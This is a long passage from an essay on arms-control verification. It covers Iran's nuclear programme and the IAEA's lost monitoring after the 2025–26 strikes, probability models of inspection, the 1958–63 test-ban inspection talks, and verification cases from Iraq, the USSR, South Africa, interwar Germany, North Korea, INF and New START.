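| Under the 2015 limits | about 12 months | about 11 months |
| January 2021 | 3–4 months | about 2–3 months |
| February 2023 | about 12 days | −25 days |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | −30 to −23 days |

As a rival's breakout time shortens, a government loses its slower and milder responses first. By 2023, sanctions would have arrived more than three weeks after Iran had the material for a bomb, and would then have needed time to work. The 24 days once allowed for settling a dispute over access would also have been longer than the breakout time. Only military force was still fast enough to stop Iran from making the material.

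The estimates were also becoming less certain. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made and tested centrifuges. The Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reports that Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, warned the IAEA's board that Iran was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to keep track of the programme. A breakout estimate depends on both the amount of uranium and the number of centrifuges. Inspectors could still weigh the uranium at Natanz, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere.

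### The strikes of June 2025

Inspectors still knew a great deal about the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of enriched uranium at an estimated 9,874.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, about 49 times what the 2015 agreement allowed. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent and could contain 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that this material would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it, and those 8 kilograms contained at most a fifth of a significant quantity.

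On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, because for years it had not cooperated fully over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked the next day. Murphy and Götz (2026) report in *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* that the IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the attack. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

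Iran accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that attacks followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. The timing alone is weak evidence that the findings caused the attacks, because a state needs far longer than a day to prepare a campaign of that size. But the case fits the commitment problem. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, and their measurements showed a rival getting steadily closer to a bomb. Accurate information like this can make an attack seem more urgent.

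The strikes destroyed one of Iran's three operating enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025). The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also ended the measurements needed to estimate that time, so other governments could no longer calculate how much warning they would have, even if it was more than before.

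The IAEA lost what is called continuity of knowledge. Inspectors seal containers, keep cameras on them and check the records so that they can rely on earlier measurements instead of measuring every container again on every visit. After a long enough gap in monitoring, they cannot assume that a container still holds what it once did, so they have to measure what remains and reconstruct what happened while they were away.

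### From partial access to almost none

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. That agreement, which Iran accepted in 1974 under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), does not depend on the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, but to none of the bombed ones.

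European governments had meanwhile started the process of restoring United Nations sanctions. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that they did so because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or accounted for the uranium. The sanctions returned in late September. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead the same day. In this case the response to missing information immediately reduced access further, although Iran might have refused access to the bombed sites anyway.

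Satellite images provided some of the information that inspectors could not. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked for access to the complex, and Iran replied that the site had been the target of illegal attacks.

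Grossi attended indirect US-Iran talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all its inspections there. The strikes killed Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Gabbard's assessment a year earlier had relied partly on what Khamenei had decided. Even if it was right when she gave it, it was a much poorer guide to what Iran would do after his death.

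### The position in late 2026

The heaviest fighting eased in April 2026. Negotiations on Iran's nuclear programme were under way in June, according to the IAEA. They had produced no new limits by mid-November, when The Business Times reported that further talks with Washington looked increasingly unlikely. Inspectors returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) quotes Grossi telling the council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation".

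On 13 November Grossi reported that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), correctly stressed that this did not prove any diversion to weapons. Grossi had told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, but satellites are better at detecting construction than at finding a few hundred kilograms of stored uranium.

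Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* notes that the IAEA should check highly enriched uranium every month under its own guidelines. By mid-November 2026 it had not done so in Iran for 17 months. It also did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran gives both legal and military reasons for refusing inspections. In early February it told the IAEA that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The European Union's diplomatic service has since told the agency's board that there is no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune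 also reports that he suspected the inspection request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. At a board meeting four days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

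Inspections could give an attacker the information needed to strike Iran again. An inspector who confirmed that the uranium had survived, and where it was, would report this to the IAEA's board, which includes the United States. Washington has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says this could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, since refusing inspections would also hide a weapons effort. Grossi has promised Iran that his staff will try to protect confidential information.

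Inspectors were in Iran almost daily when the bombing began in 2025, which gives little support to The Jewish Press's argument that openness is the surest protection against attack. But Iran was then enriching uranium to 60 per cent and withholding cooperation over undeclared sites, so the case can't show how safe a fully open state would have been. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a rival that cannot see the uranium may assume the worst and attack.

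Grossi has proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring the inspectors back. Even with full access, they would find it difficult to measure the missing 60 per cent uranium precisely enough, because less than a tenth of it, about 42 kilograms, would contain a significant quantity of uranium-235. If the inspectors found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, they would still have to work out whether the rest had been destroyed, buried under rubble or taken away.

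## Whether inspectors find what is hidden

In Iran, inspectors at least know how much uranium they are looking for. More often, they have to find out whether a state is hiding anything. If they find nothing, the state may be honest, or the inspectors may have looked in the wrong place.

One reason to trust a clean record is that even weak inspections add up. Let p be the chance that a single inspection finds a violation, so that it misses with probability 1 − p. If the inspections are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

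1 − (1 − p)^n

Here are the results when p is 0.2.

| Inspections | Chance that all miss | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8^3 = 0.512 | 49% |
| 7 | 0.8^7 = 0.210 | 79% |
| 12 | 0.8^12 = 0.069 | 93% |

The formula's weak point is its assumption that inspections are independent. If the forbidden work is at a site that inspectors never visit, p is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many inspections there are. Usually nobody knows whether the inspectors are looking in the right places. If s is the chance that they are, the chance of detection is s × [1 − (1 − p)^n], which cannot exceed s. If s is 0.5, twelve inspections have a 47 per cent chance of success, and hundreds more would add only three percentage points.

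A clean record is less reassuring if inspectors may have been looking in the wrong places. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and twelve inspections then find nothing. If the inspectors were certainly looking in the right places, the government should lower its estimate to about 6 per cent. If there was only a 50 per cent chance that they were, it should lower its estimate to 35 per cent. If they were certainly looking in the wrong places, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

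A cheat will also try to keep s low. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) used game theory to study an inspector who can check only a fixed number of items or events, while the other side may tamper with what he samples from. Suppose two suspicious events will occur and the inspector can visit only one. If he always visits the first, the cheat will wait for the second. His best plan is to toss a coin, which gives him a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right event whatever the cheat does.

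### Earthquakes and explosions

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. The scientists at the Conference of Experts, held in Geneva in the summer of 1958, thought tests in the air and at sea would be fairly easy to detect. But seismic waves may be the only sign of a deep underground test, and earthquakes produce them too.

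Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the only method of telling explosions from earthquakes that the scientists accepted. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first wave should move the ground down at some stations. When the event is small, background noise can hide that first movement. A government could also make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at its own stations, so the Western scientists did not want to rely on stations run by the host country.

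The scientists had data from only one contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons in 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They recommended a worldwide network of about 170 control posts, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at about 20 a year and the Americans at about 100.

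New American tests that October seemed to show the problem was much worse. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China probably had between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the right number was about zero, according to Richards and Zavales. Soviet scientists had correctly challenged the American figures at the time, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. But the work behind those figures was so secret that the error took years to come to light.

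A dispute over muffled explosions followed. Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would not permanently deform the surrounding rock, and that this could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that a 100-kiloton test might look like a half-kiloton one. The president concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

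Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the muffling theory but indicated a reduction of less than 300-fold. It was harder to establish whether a state could muffle a test in secret. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed the idea for the government, reported that muffling ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere some 124 metres across. He doubted that this was practical. Harold Brown, then an adviser at the talks and later defence secretary, wrote in December 1959 that muffling was "much easier than had been thought". Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money working out how to evade it.

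### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 the United States and Britain proposed about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. It withdrew that offer late in 1961, then offered two or three at the end of 1962. By April 1963 the Western demand had fallen to seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev that the remaining difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Kennedy had already authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

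The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections and leave the procedures until later, while the Western governments wanted most of the procedures settled before they committed to a number. Khrushchev also regarded the inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Seven inspections would be much better than three if each had a 20 per cent chance of success, but American officials had reason to think the chance was far lower. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, written in 1963 for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed four things that all had to go right. Instruments had to detect the explosion, officials had to pick it out from other suspicious events, the search area had to include the test site, and the team had to find proof once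 it got there. The scientists' report had estimated that a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Smith put the chance of discovering a violation at one in 100 with five inspections a year, or three in 100 with six inspections and more generous assumptions.

A rough calculation shows why the figures were so low. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events a year, one of them a secret test, and officials choose seven at random to inspect. If the other three chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented numbers), the chance of proving the violation is 0.9 × 7/60 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 4 per cent.

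| Suspicious events a year | Inspections a year | Chance of proving one secret test |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2% |
| 60 | 7 | 4% |
| 60 | 20 | 12% |
| 25 | 7 | 10% |

The last row shows that ruling out earthquakes can help about as much as greatly increasing inspections. This was a realistic hope in 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and thought that other information might eliminate up to half of them.

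Inspectors also have a better chance if the cheat needs more than one test, as it probably would to develop a new weapon. With ten secret tests, each with a 4.2 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors prove at least one is 1 − 0.958^10, or about 35 per cent. With three inspections instead of seven, the chance is about 17 per cent.

Smith thought low odds made inspection dangerous as well as weak, because a poorly inspected ban would encourage complacency. He preferred a moratorium without inspection, provided the United States stayed ready to resume testing. He also pointed out that if secret underground tests could not change the military balance, as some argued, the United States didn't need inspectors, which was roughly Moscow's position.

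The three governments gave up on a complete ban that summer. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests eliminated the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in Geneva.

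### Who decides what is adequate

Kennedy discussed the test ban with his senior advisers on the same day as Smith's memorandum. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, agreed that there were about 60 suspicious events a year and said that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). Smith had looked at similar numbers of inspections and thought the public would find the odds unconvincing. McNamara was willing to accept more doubt because he thought the United States would be in more danger without a test ban than with one.

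Nancy Gallagher argues that disagreements like this are fundamentally political. Her book *The Politics of Verification* (not the SIPRI chapter of the same title cited earlier) follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. It finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. As Daley (2026) summarises her reasoning in *Proving the Negative*, technical evidence narrows the range of sensible answers, because instruments have known limits and false alarms have measurable rates, but political actors decide how much risk to tolerate within that range. Opponents of a ban could assume the easiest conditions for muffling an explosion and treat any remaining possibility of a hidden test as disqualifying. Supporters could stress how hard it would be to dig the hole and what would happen to a state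 that was caught.

The record mostly supports her. The Joint Chiefs wanted an energetic test programme to achieve or maintain American superiority, so probably no number of inspections would have satisfied them. The Soviet figure of two or three inspections did not come from a calculation either. An article in *Science & Global Security* (1993) makes the harsher charge that, in later negotiations, opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw.

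But factual mistakes mattered too. If officials had known how few earthquakes resembled a five-kiloton explosion, three inspections might have met the standard they thought required seven. In the calculation above, three inspections of five suspicious events would have a 22 per cent chance of proving a secret test, a much better chance than seven inspections of 60 would have. When better data began to arrive in 1962, the Soviet Union took the data as proof that inspection was unnecessary. The Americans reduced their demands but still insisted on inspection.

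### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors under a test ban would at least have had a list of suspicious events to choose from, but inspectors in Iraq before 1991 had only Iraq's own list of declared sites.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the fuel for two research reactors, and always found it there. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods. One used calutrons, large machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Most specialists considered calutrons obsolete. Some of the enrichment work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors didn't enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. American intelligence also failed to recognise the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, before the Gulf War.

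So the chance of detection, p, was high for the reactor fuel and zero for nearly everything else, and more routine visits would not have helped. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and its visits to the reactors gave it none.

Even the reassurance about the fuel was weaker than it seemed. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors correctly found the fuel still in place that November, but Iraq intended to seize it before they could respond, a plan that the war interrupted.

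The secret programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector and American intelligence also helped them. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The episode shows how much inspectors can find once they know where to look, but it is little evidence of what a state would accept in peacetime, because it took a military defeat to get them this access.

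### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments that keep the treaty's official records, was secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on under Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

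There were signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible for the outbreak.

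Inspectors might not have exposed the Soviet programme years earlier. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites that Pasechnik had helped them to identify. They saw equipment that looked far too large or too well protected for civilian research, but their hosts obstructed them and insisted that the work was defensive. The visitors left more suspicious but without proof. A laboratory can destroy its cultures and disinfect its equipment before a visit, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Inspection would probably have made the programme smaller and harder to run, but the 1991 visits suggest that it might not have proved that the programme was offensive.

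### Reconstructing production in South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in July 1991. The IAEA then had to check that South Africa had declared all its nuclear material, including everything its enrichment plants had made. The crucial plant for the weapons programme was a pilot facility that had produced highly enriched uranium until 1990.

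Inspectors can check an enrichment plant's past production by comparing the uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed into it with the total in the enriched product and the waste. The two amounts should be equal. South Africa gave inspectors its enrichment plant's operating records, let them interview the plant's staff and invited them to visit any site they had reason to see. An early calculation showed an apparent discrepancy. After about two years, the IAEA concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

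The method can't give an exact answer. If a plant leaves 300 tonnes of waste uranium and inspectors mismeasure its uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, their estimate is off by 30 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 25 kilograms that count as a significant quantity. The records and interviews therefore mattered a great deal, because a false account is much harder to sustain when the daily logs, electricity bills and engineers' memories all agree with the measurements.

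South Africa also disclosed its programme in stages. President F. W. de Klerk did not announce that the country had built nuclear weapons until March 1993, so for well over a year inspectors checked uranium without being officially told that some of it had come from bombs. The state had already destroyed many of the weapons documents. Even so, the case was unusually favourable for inspectors, because South Africa had given up the programme and wanted the world to believe it. A state that is still hiding something has no reason to make its old records easy to check.

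### The Additional Protocol and "no indication"

In response to Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 as a supplement to ordinary safeguards agreements. States choose whether to accept it.

Declarations cover much more. Besides its nuclear material, a state reports its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also go to more places. They may visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for other work. This access would have covered the buildings at Tuwaitha that they never entered.

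The third change expands where the IAEA can seek environmental samples. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, whose isotopes can reveal enrichment that a state has not reported. The IAEA had started taking these samples at declared sites before 1997, and the protocol lets it ask to take them at other places it chooses. If the state cannot give access to such a place, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the IAEA's needs at nearby places or by other means.

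All this raises s, but inspectors still can't search a whole country. They need a reason to pick a location, and much of the search for that reason is desk work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as trade data, news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Software collects open-source material twice a day, and analysts responsible for particular countries check it by hand. To keep an enrichment plant secret, a state has to hide it from all of these sources, though a careful state may be able to hide it from several at once.

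When the IAEA reports "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material or activities, as in the broader conclusion described earlier, it means that this evaluation found no sign of them, which does not prove that there are none. The IAEA also does not state how likely it was to notice a hidden programme. That likelihood would be very hard to estimate because nobody knows how many hidden plants inspectors have missed.

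That missing number determines how reassuring the statement is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a secret programme. If the evaluation would reveal such a programme 60 per cent of the time, a finding of "no indication" lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it would reveal one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent.

The statement is also narrower than it may sound, because the protocol's declarations mainly cover nuclear material and the means of producing it. States do not have to include work on a bomb's explosives and electronics, and environmental samples would not reveal such work if it involved no nuclear material.

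## What happened after violations were found or aims changed

When inspectors or satellites detect a violation, the result depends on what governments do next, the question Iklé raised in 1961. Several times since 1919, governments have known for years that a rival was breaking an agreement, and they have responded very differently. Other agreements ended for reasons that had little to do with any violation.

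### Germany, 1919 to 1936

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and banned it from having tanks, aircraft or a general staff. From January 1920 an Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, with several hundred officers at its largest, visited barracks, forts and factories all over Germany. It oversaw the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and several million rifles. Heavy guns are hard to hide and slow to replace, and this part of German disarmament largely worked.

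The commission had much less success with people, plans and work abroad. The army kept its general staff but called it the Troop Office, and trained men beyond the permitted total. Krupp developed guns with the Swedish firm Bofors. A German-run office in the Netherlands designed submarines, and from the mid-1920s German pilots trained in secret at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. The commission had no right to inspect in any of those countries.

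The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission's work inside Germany almost stopped in 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr. The commission began a general inspection in September 1924 and by January had found many violations. In response, the Allies kept their troops in the area around Cologne for about a year after they were due to leave on 10 January 1925, until Germany had given way on some of the outstanding points and signed the Locarno treaties on its western borders.

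By then Britain in particular cared more about reconciliation with a seemingly peaceful German republic than about hidden weapons. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, and former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament. That same month the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspection commission, which left on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations kept the right to investigate German armaments but never used it.

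Hitler came to power in 1933. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription. Britain, France and Italy jointly protested in April, but in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's, far above the Versailles limit. When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, neither Britain nor France used force.

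The commission reported serious violations ten years before Germany rearmed openly, so the warning did not come too late. But different governments, with different aims, carried out the violations of the 1920s and the rearmament of the 1930s. The earlier secret work gave Hitler trained officers and pilots as well as weapons designs, but he alone decided to build a mass army. If inspectors had still been in Germany in 1933, they would probably have raised the alarm quickly. This probably would not have changed much, since Britain and France did so little even once Germany was rearming openly.

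### The Krasnoyarsk radar

American satellites found the radar near Krasnoyarsk in the summer of 1983, some years after construction began. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that it almost certainly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union went on building. In September 1987 it let American congressmen walk around the unfinished site, and a month later it announced a halt to the work. The United States then said it would not conclude a treaty on strategic arms until the radar was gone. In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, promised to dismantle it without conditions, and in October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

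The complaint about the radar took six years to settle, but the United States could wait that long without much risk. The radar never operated. Even a working radar would have contributed little to a nationwide defence without large numbers of interceptor missiles, which would have taken years to build and which satellites would probably have seen. Later Soviet accounts suggest that the military wanted the radar for early warning and chose the site because building further north would have cost much more. If so, the Soviet Union did violate the treaty, but not as the first step in a breakout.

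The political change in Moscow that Dodge credits probably explains most of the result, since the same complaint had achieved nothing under Mikhail Gorbachev's predecessors. But Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty, and the American refusal to sign one gave him a reason to give up the radar.

Perkovich, in *No Losers*, counts the Krasnoyarsk radar as a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that the Soviet Union corrected. The treaty survived that proven violation, but Perkovich points out that the United States left it in 2002, while Russia was complying, because American officials now wanted to be free to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea.

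### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. That May it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and laboratories used them to date the separation.

The IAEA could date North Korea's plutonium separation because plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9 per cent after two years, and between 13 and 14 per cent after three. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not just once. It could not tell how much, so the undeclared amount might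 have been grams or kilograms.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste from the earlier work. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past production. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied plans to bomb Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang that June made a settlement possible.

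Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and its work on two larger reactors, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. North Korea did not have to resolve the 1992 discrepancy until key parts of the new reactors were ready for delivery, and the project never reached that stage.

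The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But during the freeze it was also acquiring centrifuge technology from Pakistan. In October 2002 American officials confronted it with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors at the end of December. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

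North Korea tested a nuclear device 14 years after inspectors found the discrepancy and 45 months after expelling them. The 8,000 fuel rods held roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium, about three significant quantities, and other governments knew North Korea could use it to make weapons. They had plenty of time to respond but few good options. An attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. From August 2003, the United States instead pursued talks with North Korea and four of North Korea's neighbours. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

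It is harder to say whether North Korea's aims changed. It may have wanted a bomb throughout and used the freeze to gain time, or it may have been willing to trade the programme away until relations with Washington deteriorated. Inspectors at Yongbyon could not tell which was true, because a frozen reactor would look the same in both cases.

### The INF Treaty

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors counted the declared missiles, watched crews burn, blow up or crush them, and returned to check that the bases stayed closed. Watching missiles being destroyed is about as certain as verification gets, because it leaves inspectors very little to infer. The inspections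 ended on schedule in 2001.

According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that he thought Russia had disguised the missile by testing it first to long range from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Either set of tests could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile that the treaty banned.

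The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia had deployed the missile by early 2017, according to American officials. The NATO allies did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018, partly because Washington had kept much of its evidence secret. Russia denied the accusation and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. It displayed a launch canister in January 2019, but this could not establish how far the missile flew. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

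In August 2019 the United States left the treaty, citing Russian violations, as RUSI's *New START Expiry* notes. This was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, because it freed the United States to build the same missiles but did not make Russia give up any. American officials had another reason to leave, since China had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have seen the balance similarly. If military capabilities shift after an agreement and the limits begin to favour one side, the other becomes interested in cheating or leaving. He thinks the parties may then have to adjust the balance to preserve the agreement.

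Longer inspections might not have helped, because American inspectors had watched the gate of one factory and a different company made the 9M729 missile elsewhere. American intelligence found the missile about four years before Russia deployed it, but the United States had no way to make Russia stop.

### New START

New START, which came into force on 5 February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. This last limit was meant to prevent a quick breakout, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

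Satellite images can show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The treaty therefore relied heavily on what the two governments told each other. Twice a year, each declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. In between, they notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. For example, a submarine entering long-term maintenance unloads its missiles, so its warheads no longer count as deployed. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) gives a figure of about 2,000 notifications a year.

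Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could check up to ten missiles a year this way.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Russia has 400 deployed missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on 40 of them, which would take it less than 3 per cent over the limit. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one false declaration. If only ten missiles carried an extra warhead, the chance would fall to 22 per cent. The inspections were therefore a strong deterrent to large false declarations, but less of a deterrent to small ones.

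New START's verification system ran almost at full capacity for nine years. By 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. They agreed to suspend inspections that year because of COVID-19. When the United States was ready to resume in 2022, Russia refused.

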